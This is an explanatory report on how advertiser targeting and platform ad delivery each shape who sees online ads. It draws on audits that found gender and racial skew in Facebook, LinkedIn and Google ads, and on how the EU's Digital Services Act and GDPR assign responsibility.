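# Advertiser targeting, platform ad delivery and responsibility for AI systems that choose their audiences

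## How do an advertiser and a platform each shape an audience?

Online advertisers pay websites, apps and social networks to show messages to their users. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same ad in every copy, an online platform can show each person a different ad, which its software picks while the page loads. The largest sellers of such ads include Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

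An advertiser and a platform both shape who sees an ad. Through targeting, the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see it, by age, place, interests or a list of named people, and can exclude others. Then, whenever a user has a free ad slot on the screen, the platform's system picks one ad from all those the user is eligible to see. These choices, called delivery, determine which eligible users see a given ad. Skew is the difference in make-up between the audience the advertiser allowed and the audience the ad reached.

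Journalists and regulators looked at targeting first. In 2016 reporters from ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, ran Facebook housing ads that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities", as Ali, Korolova and colleagues recount in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). But delivery, the platform's own choice of who sees an ad, can also leave out a group, even if the advertiser didn't exclude it. Much of the law on the subject depends on whether rules against abusive targeting also cover delivery, and on who is responsible for an audience that nobody requested. These questions also arise outside advertising, because similar software chooses the videos and posts that people see.

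### What the advertiser sets

When an advertiser creates an ad, it submits the ad's content, chooses an audience and states what it will pay. The industry calls the content (headline, text, pictures or video, and a link) the "creative". The platform reviews the ad against its policies and starts delivering it once it is approved.

Advertisers on Facebook could choose an audience by age, gender and location, and also by more than 1,000 ready-made attributes and hundreds of thousands of free-form ones, according to earlier research that Ali and colleagues cite. An advertiser can also upload the names, addresses or phone numbers of the people it wants to reach, which the platform then matches to accounts. Facebook calls the result a custom audience. A phone number alone can be enough for a match. When Ali and colleagues uploaded lists of a million randomly generated North American phone numbers,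 Facebook reported finding about 220,000 users for each list. A custom audience can also come from a tracking pixel, a piece of code that an advertiser puts on its own website to tell the platform who visited.

Two further settings also shape the audience. One is the optimisation goal, the result the advertiser wants, such as views, clicks, purchases or app installations. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, a developer page updated in June 2026, Facebook uses this goal to decide "which people get your ad". In Meta's example of a campaign to promote an app, if the advertiser chooses reach as the goal, $10 buys views from about 1,000 people in a day. If it chooses installations, it can bid $10 for each one, and Facebook delivers the ad to people who are more likely to install the app. The criteria for who may see the ad can be identical in both cases.

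The advertiser also sets a daily or lifetime budget, and Facebook bids on its behalf within that limit. An advertiser with a small budget tends to lose the auctions for the users who attract the most bids. If those users mostly belong to one sex or ethnic group, the budget alone can skew the audience. Ali and colleagues found that it did when they ran identical ads at different budgets.

### What the platform does with each free slot

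When a user opens the app, the system considers only the ads whose audience includes that user. Social Media Today, a trade publication, quotes Facebook's explanation that the advertiser's audience determines who is eligible to see each ad, and that an auction then picks the winning ad for each person.

On a platform of Meta's size, the filter still leaves far too many ads to examine closely in a fraction of a second, so the platform next makes a shortlist, a step engineers call retrieval. A Meta engineering post from December 2024 describes Andromeda, the company's retrieval system, which cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand. Larger models then work out which of those to show. Retrieval is already personalized, and an ad it drops for a given user never enters that user's auction, however high the advertiser's bid. Retrieval therefore narrows an ad's audience before the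 auction begins.

Next, according to Facebook, machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to take the action the advertiser wants. They use the user's behaviour on and off Facebook, the ad's content, the time of day and how people have interacted with ads before. Tools such as the tracking pixel, which reports purchases on other companies' websites, supply the data on behaviour off Facebook. The more purchases a shop's pixel reports, the better Facebook gets at finding likely buyers.

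The auction then combines the prediction with the bid. *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*, which Facebook issued to advertisers in 2018, sets out the usual formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + user value

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for one result, such as a purchase. The estimated action rate is the probability that showing the ad to this person will produce that result. Multiplying the two converts the price per result into a price for one showing, or impression, of the ad. User value measures the ad's quality, including the experience after the click, predicted and actual reactions to the ad, both good and bad, and how often the person has already seen it. According to Facebook's explainer, hiding or reporting an ad also counts against it, as do sensational wording and an image crammed with text. The ad with the highest total value wins the slot, so a low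 bid can beat a high one if its ad has a higher estimated action rate or user value.

Facebook has not always defined the terms in the same way. In the wording that Ali and colleagues quoted in 2019, the action rate concerned users in general, and the quality term included the estimate of how interesting a given user would find the ad. The difference has little effect on who sees an ad, because the score depends on the individual user under both definitions.

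Outsiders know these steps only in outline. Platforms also hold back ads that a person has just seen and spread each budget over the life of the campaign. Ali and colleagues noted that the companies documented none of this well. Once an ad is running, Facebook tells the advertiser the age, gender and location of the people it has reached, but not their race. An advertiser can therefore notice some kinds of skew afterwards, but cannot see the predictions and rival bids that produced them.

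Google's Display Network, which places ads on other websites, similarly ranks them by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to the company's help page *About the Display Network ad auction*. Advertisers can choose to pay only for conversions, such as sales. Google then earns nothing from an impression that doesn't lead to a conversion, so it has a direct interest in predicting who will respond.

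Outside the big platforms, more firms are involved in deciding who sees an ad. When a news site sells an ad slot in an open auction, an ad exchange collects the bids, and other intermediaries act for the site and for the advertisers. The site may not know which criteria were used to place an ad on its page. Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube mostly run the whole process themselves, so one company has the information for each platform on how an ad reached its audience.

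### A job ad open to everyone

Ad delivery can narrow an audience that the advertiser left open. Suppose a company advertises a job on a social network, allows every adult in its city to see the ad and bids €20 per application. For simplicity, this example leaves out the quality term and assumes one predicted application rate for all men and another for all women.

The system predicts that 0.5% of the men who see the job ad will apply, and 0.3% of the women. At the company's bid of €20 per application, showing the ad to a man is worth €20 × 0.005, or €0.10, and showing it to a woman is worth €20 × 0.003, or €0.06. A rival ad, perhaps for a phone contract, is worth €0.08 whoever sees it. The job ad therefore wins the auction for every man and loses it for every woman, so only men see it even though the company targeted everyone.

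The system can do this without data on anybody's sex. It estimates a rate for each person from past behaviour, and if that behaviour differs on average between men and women, the estimates will too. The result looks like good value by the measure the company chose because, at €0.08 per impression, an application costs €16 if it comes from a man and almost €27 if it comes from a woman.

The same skew can arise when the system predicts that men and women are equally likely to apply. If it expects 0.4% of each group to apply, every impression is worth €0.08 to the company. But if rival advertisers pay €0.10 to reach a woman and only €0.05 to reach a man, perhaps because shops compete harder for female customers, the job ad again wins every auction to reach a man and loses every auction to reach a woman. The skew now comes entirely from price, so even a perfectly accurate and even-handed prediction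 of who will apply would not remove it.

If the company notices, it could raise its bid. To win impressions to women, it would need to offer more than €26.67 per application in the first case and more than €25 in the second. Or it could change the optimisation goal from applications to reach and pay a flat €0.09 per impression, so that the prediction of who will apply no longer affects its bid. The ad would then reach women again in the first case but not in the second, where an impression to a woman still costs €0.10.

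| Set-up | Value of showing the ad to a man | Best rival for a man | Value of showing the ad to a woman | Best rival for a woman | Who sees the job ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions differ, €20 per application | €0.10 | €0.08 | €0.06 | €0.08 | Men only |
| Prices differ, €20 per application | €0.08 | €0.05 | €0.08 | €0.10 | Men only |
| Predictions differ, €0.09 per impression | €0.09 | €0.08 | €0.09 | €0.08 | Everyone |
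| Prices differ, €0.09 per impression | €0.09 | €0.05 | €0.09 | €0.10 | Men only |

In real auctions, predictions vary from person to person and rival bids change by the minute, so an ad's audience is usually skewed toward one group but seldom made up entirely of it. The skew may also reinforce itself. If an ad reaches few women, the system gets little data on how women respond to it and so has little basis for correcting an estimate that is too low, unless the platform deliberately shows the ad to some of them.

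### When the criteria become suggestions

The job example assumes that the platform shows the ad only to people who meet the advertiser's criteria, which is less and less true on the large platforms.

Lookalike audiences were an early step. The advertiser supplies a source list, such as its existing customers. Facebook's system identifies what the company calls "the common qualities of the people in it" and builds an audience of other users who share them. Google and Pinterest had their own versions when Ali and colleagues were writing. The advertiser picks the people to match and the platform determines what counts as similar, without either having to name a trait. If an employer uploads a list of its mostly male engineers, the people most like them may well be men, even though the employer didn't ask for men.

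Meta now also loosens the criteria themselves. *Advantage Targeting*, another Meta developer page from June 2026, lists 21 optimisation goals for which Meta turns on expansion beyond the lookalike audiences and detailed interests that the advertiser selected. They include clicks, app installations, subscribers, store visits and purchases on the advertiser's own website. The setting is view-only, so advertisers with these goals can see that the expansion is on but cannot switch it off there. This form of expansion does not change the location, age, gender or exclusion criteria.

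Advantage+ audience is a broader option. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* explains that it enlarges the pool of people the delivery system may search, and that only location, minimum age, language and the exclusion of custom audiences stay fixed, not gender. If an advertiser enters an age range of 25 to 35, the system resets the binding limits to their defaults. The advertiser can then fix a minimum age only between 18 and 25, and the maximum stays at 65. Jon Loomer's *Do you have Advantage+ Audience?*, an older note by an advertising consultant, describes the age range, gender, interests and lookalikes as "just a suggestion" that Meta can and will go well beyond. If the advertiser suggests nothing, the system looks for an audience based on past purchases, pixel data and reactions to the ad.

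Whether an ad uses Advantage+ audience depends partly on how much the advertiser specifies. In current versions of the interface through which software creates ads, the option is on by default for a new ad set (a group of ads that share an audience and budget) if the advertiser leaves age, gender, interests and custom audiences at their standard values, or allows Meta to go beyond each of those criteria. An advertiser that enters firm criteria gets an error message until it explicitly chooses yes or no. Loomer noted that the option did not appear for Meta's "special ad categories", which cover fields such as employment (as in the job example), housing and credit. Even there, the ordinary auction still picks among the eligible users.

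In fully automated campaigns, the advertiser may set almost no audience criteria. Google's main product of this kind is Performance Max, which runs a single campaign across Google's services, including Search and YouTube. The advertiser provides a goal, a budget and creative material, and the system uses any audience the advertiser describes as a hint. In *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025*, Zard, Goga and colleagues list Performance Max, lookalike targeting and AI-based delivery among the forms of advertising that carry significant risk for individuals. They warn that companies may read EU rules so narrowly that they exclude these forms. In *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, Hale (2026) reported in June that Meta's advertisers would need to supply only context and guidance.

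Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that advertisers were spending more than $75 billion a year through its end-to-end Advantage+ tools, up from $60 billion three quarters earlier (Meta, 2025). Advertising on Meta's apps brought in $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $238 billion at an annual rate, so the end-to-end tools account for a little under a third. That share counts only spending through the full package of automation, but delivery also picks the audience for ordinary auctioned ads.

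Platforms have a commercial case for automating campaigns, and advertisers have reasons to accept it. Meta cited Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that had been setting up each campaign by hand. After switching to campaigns with automated audiences, placements and budgets, the brand got 13% more purchases. Meta chose this success story to present to investors, and it covers sales but not the make-up of the audience behind the extra purchases.

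Meta is also changing how it scores ads. In the same call, it announced its Generative Recommender, which uses large language models to consider an ad's content and a person's preferences together and predict the best ad for that person. The older approach scored each candidate separately. Meta has put the first such model into retrieval, the stage that picks the shortlist, while its June documentation still describes an auction that weighs the bid against the probability of a result. That formula therefore remains a fair guide to how an ad wins the auction, but a growing part of the selection happens in the retrieval model, which produces no separate score for each ad that outsiders could compare.

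Platforms are also taking over the ad's content, which advertisers have long controlled. The delivery system uses that content to predict how people will respond, so a new picture can change who sees the ad, as Ali and colleagues observed. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reported that Meta's terms from 30 October 2026 make advertisers solely responsible for the changes its AI makes to their ads. Those terms concern the ad's content. If an AI edit also changes the audience, the advertiser is contractually responsible for the edit even though it chose neither the picture nor the people who see it.

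### The legal vocabulary

European law describes these activities in terms that do not correspond exactly to targeting and delivery. Most of these terms come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, interests, economic situation or movements. An advertiser that selects "interested in budget travel" relies on profiling that the platform has already done. An estimate, based on a user's past behaviour, that they have a 0.5% chance of applying for a job also fits this definition. Zard and colleagues count all personalised advertising as profiling-based. They contrast it with contextual advertising, which matches ads to the surrounding content, as when a shoe company advertises next to an article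 on marathons.

The context in which an ad appears can still reveal a viewer's personal traits. The same researchers point out that a seller of health supplements can place its ads on videos titled "Coping with depression" and so reach people likely to have the condition, without processing anyone's data. The video serves as a proxy, an apparently neutral signal that stands in for a personal trait.

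Article 9(1) of the GDPR lists special categories of especially sensitive personal data, including data that reveal a person's health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a job ad that reaches only men mainly raises a question of discrimination law, which does protect people on those grounds. An ad for a diabetes clinic raises a question about special-category data if the system steers it towards people who behave like diabetics, even if neither the advertiser nor the platform entered "diabetes" in a targeting field. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling with such data, but lawyers disagree about how much of ad delivery the ban covers.

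A controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and two parties that decide this together are joint controllers. A shop that uploads its customer list has clearly decided to use those people's data for advertising, and the platform clearly decides which signals feed its prediction models. It is harder to say who the controller is in cases between these, because the advertiser chooses the goal of the processing (such as more applications) and starts it, while the platform chooses everything about the method.

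A recommender system automatically suggests, ranks or prioritises information for a platform's users. On Facebook's Video tab, for example, the software gathers videos that might interest a user, narrows them to about 1,000 with a lightweight model, and then predicts which ones the user is most likely to engage with, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*. Ad delivery works in much the same way but also uses a bid. Meta tells users that the ads in the video feed do not come from this AI, but it has described Andromeda to engineers as one stage of an "ads recommendation system". In July 2026 it told investors that it was building models to recommend ordinary content and ads at the same time.

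## How much does the platform's choice change who sees an ad?

The platform's choice can change almost none of an ad's audience or nearly all of it. When researchers bought Facebook ads with the same target audience, budget and schedule, one ad's viewers were more than 75% men and another's were more than 90% women. Other pairs of ads have differed by a few percentage points or by no measurable amount. The gap depends mainly on the content of the ads and on the result the advertiser pays for.

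### Same targeting, different audience

Early studies could show a skew but not its cause. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google was more likely to show ads suggesting an arrest record beside searches for names given mostly to Black babies. She could not tell whether the advertisers, their rivals or Google's system produced the pattern.

In a field test published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran Facebook ads for careers in science and technology. The ads were meant for both sexes, but more men than women saw them. Yet Facebook had more female users, and women were more likely to click, as Ali and colleagues recount. Lambrecht and Tucker proposed that fewer women saw the ads because women cost more to reach.

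Ali and colleagues ran the same ad to the same target audience at six daily budgets, from $1 to $50. Raising the budget alone cut the share of men among the people reached from more than 55% at the lowest budgets to less than 45% at the highest. The pattern was the same whether the ad targeted random lists of phone numbers or all US users.

The researchers then held the budget constant and varied the content. An ad for bodybuilding went to more than 75% men on average, and one for cosmetics to more than 90% women. To find out which part of the ad mattered, the researchers reduced both to a web link and a blank picture. The bodybuilding ad's audience was then 48% men and the cosmetics ad's 40%. Restoring the headline and text changed little, but restoring the picture brought back almost the whole gap. When they swapped the two pictures six and a half hours into a run, the proportions of men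 and women reversed within an hour, although neither men nor women had significantly changed how often they clicked.

That speed suggested that Facebook's software was responding to the picture itself, not to users' reactions. The researchers checked by making pictures 98% transparent, so that a person sees a white square but a program can still read the image. Among all US users, the stereotypically masculine pictures reached about 58% men and the feminine ones about 44%, and the results were the same for the invisible versions. The viewers of the invisible versions cannot have caused the difference, because they all saw blank squares. Facebook had predicted who would be interested before anyone responded, presumably from how people had reacted to similar pictures in the past.

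The same thing happened with ads for real jobs and homes. The table shows the audiences Ali and colleagues measured. Within each group, all the ads had identical targeting.

| Ad | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| List of the year's best albums | 45% white |
| Best country albums | 80% white |
| Best hip-hop albums | 13% white |
| Lumber industry jobs | 90% men, 72% white |
| Janitor jobs | over 65% women, over 75% Black |
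| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Taxi driver jobs | 75% Black |
| Homes to rent or buy | 51% to 72% Black, depending on the ad |

The researchers had bought only a few hundred ads, for about $8,500, so they could not say how Facebook delivered other advertisers' lumber ads. They were concerned about skew in ads for jobs and housing, where the law protects equal access, but did not think all skew was wrong. Few people would object to an ad for a country music list reaching country music fans. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, replicated the job-ad results with European audiences in 2020.

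### How an auditor separates delivery from everything else

An outside auditor sees only a report of who the ad reached, not the auction or the platform's predictions. If the report shows that 60% were men, the predictions may have favoured men, but more men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have bid more for women.

Auditors avoid this problem by running two ads at the same time, aimed at the same people, with the same budget and goal. Anything other than content that raises the share of men for one ad should raise it for the other too. The auditors then compare the two shares with each other instead of with 50%. If both ads reach 60% men, the auditors have found no bias in how the platform treats their content. If one reaches 60% and the other 50%, the difference comes from their content.

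Copies of one ad can bid against each other, so auditors may give each copy its own randomly drawn audience. They also avoid reusing an audience, because the platform may have learned in an earlier test which people in that audience respond.

Race is harder to measure because Facebook does not report it. North Carolina's public voter records include race, so Ali and colleagues uploaded lists of Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others. They could then infer viewers' race from where Facebook reported showing the ad. They repeated the housing test with the places reversed to check that they were not just measuring a difference between Wilmington and Charlotte. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen areas and could not be used to infer race.

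Pairing ads cancels out the effect of rival bids, but it also hides any skew that prices impose on both ads alike. For the earlier job ad that reached only men because women cost more to reach, a paired test would show two all-male audiences and no difference between them. Paired audits therefore measure the skew that comes from an ad's content, which may be less than the total. The budget experiment was needed to reveal the effect of price.

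Outsiders have to work this way because platforms release only totals. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) reports that LinkedIn, for example, breaks down an ad's audience by location, job title, industry and company but not by gender, and withholds the figure for any county with fewer than three viewers. In one set of the researchers' LinkedIn ads, between 31% and 44% of impressions fell in counties that LinkedIn did not report. Some of this secrecy protects users' privacy, and giving auditors special access would tempt advertisers to pose as auditors. But the limits on data make audits slow and expensive. The 2021 job study took months of preparation and close to $5,000 in ads, and an earlier study of political ads cost up to $13,000.

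### Jobs and colleges that should reach the same people

A platform could defend the lumber result by arguing that more men are qualified for the work. This defence might succeed, because US employment law allows employers to advertise on the basis of genuine qualifications. Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 audit to rule out this explanation by pairing jobs that require similar skills at companies whose workforces differ. Drivers for Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service, need similar skills, but by the figures the researchers cite, 98% of Domino's drivers are men and more than half of Instacart's are women. The other pairs were software engineers at the chip designer Nvidia and at Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweller.

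Each pair of ads ran three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with neutral wording and pictures and $50 per ad. In all nine Facebook runs, there was a statistically significant gender gap between the two ads' audiences, in the same direction as the gap in the existing workforces. For example, more women saw the Netflix ad than the Nvidia ad. The qualifications matched, so they cannot explain the gap.

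On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant gap. The ninth showed a barely significant gap, in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. This suggests a large platform can deliver job ads without reproducing the current makeup of the workforce. But small samples weaken this evidence. Some ads had only a few hundred impressions, compared with several thousand on Facebook, so the researchers could have missed a modest skew.

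Imana and colleagues then tested how much of Facebook's skew came from the advertiser's choice of goal. Their first ads had conversions, such as job applications, as the goal, so Facebook could fairly reply that it had done what the advertiser wanted. They ran the ads again with reach as the goal. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine runs still showed a significant gap. The advertiser's choice had increased the skew but was not its only source. In the researchers' view, the platform is responsible for any discrimination under the reach goal.

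The same team studied race instead of gender in Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and for-profit colleges have a record of seeking out minority students and leaving many graduates with low earnings. The researchers matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones that had similarly open admissions and also offered online degrees, then advertised each pair on Meta to audiences that were half Black and half white.

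With neutral pictures, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six runs, and the gap was statistically significant in five. Realistic pictures modelled on the colleges' own ads, which showed students' faces, widened the gap. In one pair it grew from 7 to 11 percentage points. The researchers also tested three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. DeVry University's ad went to an audience that was 52% Black in one run, and Colorado State's went to one that was 44% Black.

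These differences are smaller than those for lumberjacks and cashiers, and colleges are harder to match than driving jobs. Black users may be more likely to click on an ad for a college because it has long advertised to them and they know its name. The prediction would then be accurate, but the system would still pass on a pattern that the colleges' past recruiting helped create. Meta ran these ads between April 2023 and April 2024, when it was already correcting the delivery of housing ads but not education ads.

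### Political ads

Ad delivery may also cause voters to see different messages. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, bought US political ads and found a significant skew along party lines in every configuration they tried. An ad for Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, had trouble reaching conservatives even when the advertiser had chosen a conservative audience. The skew persisted for ads that looked identical to users but appeared partisan to Facebook's classifier. The researchers suspected that Facebook showed a campaign's ad to the few opponents it judged receptive, and then stopped showing it or raised the price.

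A much larger study of the 2024 European Parliament elections, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026), collected over 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from parties and candidates in 25 EU countries. Among ads that did not target by gender, it compared those from populist parties with the rest, controlling for content, timing, competition, country and targeted age groups. The "excess male share", which is men's share of viewers minus women's, was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist ads. That amounts to about three more men in every hundred viewers, half the difference implied by the paper's summary, which describes a male share 6 points higher.

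Individual countries differ widely from the averages. In Sweden, 71% of those who saw far-right parties' ads were men, while 56% of those who saw far-left parties' ads were women. In Estonia, populist ads reached more women than men. Bär and colleagues note that in Germany's 2021 federal election, the populist AfD had already reached considerably more men than non-populist parties did.

These researchers observed other people's ads instead of buying their own, so they could not run matched pairs of ads. A party can shape its audience by uploading a list of supporters as well as by setting age and gender, and a mostly male list would produce the same result as a biased system. Men may also be more receptive to populist messages, and a system built to predict engagement would pick that up. The study shows that the audiences differ across a continent-wide election, but not how much of the difference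 the platform's system caused.

### What recent audits add

Meta has rebuilt much of its ad system since 2019, so the older percentages are best treated as historical. The best recent evidence that the effect persists comes from Meta's own data. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) analyses 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers ran in spring 2025. In an A/B test, Meta randomly splits users into groups and makes each group eligible for one version of a campaign. The groups start out alike, so any difference between the people who see each version must come from the campaign settings or the delivery system. Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time, which gave them data that no outsider has.

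They compared the audiences on 86 characteristics: 14 ordinary ones, such as age and gender, and the 72 numbers Meta's system uses to summarise a user when ranking ads. For each characteristic, they divided the gap between the two audiences by the typical spread among users and counted results above 0.2 as meaningful. Across all tests, 22% of gaps exceeded this threshold. Some of those tests compared campaigns with different targeting, so this figure reflects the advertiser's choices as well as the platform's.

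A narrower comparison of 46,912 tests, in which both versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bid, separates them better. When the advertiser wanted conversions, 14.4% of gaps exceeded 0.2, compared with 5.1% when it only wanted awareness, a goal that includes reach. Imana and colleagues also found in 2021, with a few dozen ads, that the more the advertiser asks Meta to find people who will act, the more the audiences differ.

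The gap almost disappeared under still tighter settings, in awareness campaigns that used a single still image per version and showed it to each person about once. None of the gaps there exceeded 0.2, but only three of the 181,890 tests met every condition. A search of two years of data found seventeen more, with similar results. One of the researchers also got similar results in a test with five ads optimised for reach, identical placement and a limit of one showing per person per week.

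That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 audit, in which reach ads for jobs still skewed. The cap on repeat showings, the fixed placement or four years of changes to Meta's system may explain the difference, but it is unclear from the published results which. Researchers still try to guard against delivery effects. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on comments beneath social media posts, used the reach goal for this reason. Burtch and colleagues regard the divergence as intended, because it shows an advertiser how a campaign would perform in ordinary use.

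Google's system can also skew audiences, and the advertiser's goal again matters. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally because women owned fewer of the state's businesses than men did. Its contractor ran two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024 with the same keywords, location and average budget, and let Google set the bids. One campaign was set to maximise clicks and the other to maximise conversions, meaning further clicks on useful links within the agency's site.

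Among people whose gender Google had inferred, men made up 55.0% of those reached by the clicks campaign and 48.6% of those reached by the conversions campaign. Men clicked on the ad more often, while women who saw it were slightly more likely to go on to use the site. The 55% alone is weak evidence about Google's role, because search ads appear only to people who type in certain words, and more men may have searched for business advice. The gap of about six points between the two campaigns is stronger evidence, because the main difference between them was the instruction to Google.

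None of these audits covers the most automated campaigns, such as Google's Performance Max or Meta's Advantage+ audience, and the usual methods fit those campaigns poorly. The 2021 job audit switched off audience expansion to keep each ad within its uploaded list. When the platform may show an ad to people outside the list, an auditor cannot infer a viewer's race from the region where the ad appeared. Running two ads side by side could still reveal differences by age or gender, which Meta reports, but not how far the audience departed from the one the advertiser wanted, because the advertiser would have barely specified one.

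### Meta's correction and its price

Meta has also tried to remove skew from some ads. A 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice required it to use its Variance Reduction System for housing ads, and Meta later voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads. The system compared the audience an ad reached with the audience it could have reached and adjusted the bids to close the gap. Imana, Shen and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct how it worked and tested it from outside the company in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025).

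The system started from an "eligible ratio". It took everyone who matched the ad's targeting and had seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days, and calculated what share of all those ad impressions went to each group. It then worked out the "delivery ratio", each group's share of the impressions of the ad in question. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, added up over the groups

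If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. The baseline reflects who already sees ads on Meta, rather than an equal split or the make-up of the local population, so a group that spends little time on Meta counts for less.

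While the ad ran, the system repeatedly measured the variance, and a machine-learning model raised or lowered the advertiser's bid for particular users. In the earlier example of a job ad worth €0.06 for a woman against a rival's €0.08, multiplying the bid by 1.4 would raise the ad's value to €0.084 and win the slot. The model used a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance, but did not receive the user's sex or race. Meta calculated the variance using the gender people had given and an estimate of race from surname and zip code.

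Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep gender variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of ads and race variance to 10% or less for 81%. Imana and colleagues found two weaknesses in these targets. The targets count impressions, not people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also give every ad equal weight, however large. Using public data on 32,867 political ads as a proxy, the researchers calculated that leaving out the largest 19% of ads would exempt about 79% of all impressions. They did not show that Meta had done this, only that the targets allowed it.

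For their own test, the researchers ran pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads were for things like golf, hair products and colleges, because Meta might have rejected a real housing ad without the label. In the 18 pairs where they measured race, the variance without the system was always above 10%. With the system, it fell below 10% in all 18 pairs and below 5% in 15. For gender, the variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 ads.

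The researchers could not see Meta's baseline for race, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that the system had corrected. Those ads were bound to look close to that estimate if their audiences were similar. The test does show that the system brought very different ads to similar racial mixes, around 42% Black and 58% white, when their audiences would otherwise have differed.

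The correction also made ads more expensive. With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, which tended to go to Black women, the system reduced the gap partly by showing the ad to fewer people in both groups. Advertisers paid the extra cost, and their reports from Meta did not show how the system had changed their bids.

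The correction also seemed to do less where no settlement required it. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the figure was 55–60%, not far from the 60–65% the ad reached with no correction. This result comes from one ad and three audiences, but the researchers report no other independent measurement of the voluntary extension to employment and credit ads.

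Meta's official reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, could not find this out. Meta proposed the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid for it. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse totals for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, and Guidehouse recalculated the variance from those totals and checked it against the targets. It ran no test ads, had no access to Meta's internal data and received no cost data.

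Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group than a single corrected campaign, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers could not do this themselves, because they don't know their audience's race and Meta bars them from targeting housing, job and credit ads by gender. Meta could do it for them, using the estimates it already makes.

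Results on Google were less encouraging. Corpus and Koenecke split the state agency's clicks campaign by gender for six weeks in early 2025, and the share of men fell from 55.0% to 52.2%. Women cost more to reach, so equal spending still bought more views from men, and the average price of a view rose. The split also excluded everyone whose gender Google had not inferred, a group that may include more poor and non-binary people. When the researchers included those users again, the campaign became cheaper, but the share of men was 54.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the original 55.0%.

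## Whom does the Digital Services Act bind?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts almost all of its duties on the companies that run online services, and hardly any on advertisers. Its bans on profiling for ads also apply to the platform, which breaches them by showing the ad, even if the advertiser picked the audience.

### Three kinds of rule

Three kinds of rule limit how an ad reaches its audience. They are easy to confuse because each can make the same targeting option unavailable to advertisers.

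A platform can set its own targeting rules, as Meta does by barring advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by gender. Legal pressure may lead a company to adopt such a rule, but advertisers must follow it to use the service, and the company can change it. Meta's rule affects only who is eligible to see an ad, so delivery among those people can still skew by gender.

Some laws bind the advertiser. Discrimination law applies to an employer that excludes women from the audience for a job ad, and data protection law applies to a shop that uploads its customers' phone numbers. EU consumer law requires traders to disclose that a message is commercial. These laws clearly cover the advertiser's own choices, but it is less clear when they also make the advertiser responsible for the platform's choices.

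The DSA binds platforms. Article 2 limits it to "intermediary services", which carry or store other people's information, and leaves out businesses that merely use one to reach customers, such as a shoe shop that advertises on Instagram. In the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), a recital (an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law) adds that the ban on profiling with special-category data does not affect advertisers' duties under data protection law.

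If an advertiser picks a ready-made audience of people whom the platform has profiled as belonging to a certain religion, the platform, not the advertiser, breaches the DSA when it shows them the ad. The advertiser may still breach the GDPR. Early enforcement followed this division. Tech Policy Press' *The Impact of the Digital Services Act* recounts that regulators questioned platforms, including AliExpress, TikTok and Shein, about profiling for ads and about public ad records.

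### What the Act means for advertisers

The DSA treats an advertiser as a user, or "recipient of the service", a term that covers anyone who uses a service to find or spread information (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *The EU Digital Services Act*). This status mostly brings rights. If a platform removes an ad, it must give the advertiser its reasons, and the advertiser can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an outside body. But the platform must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, including ads.

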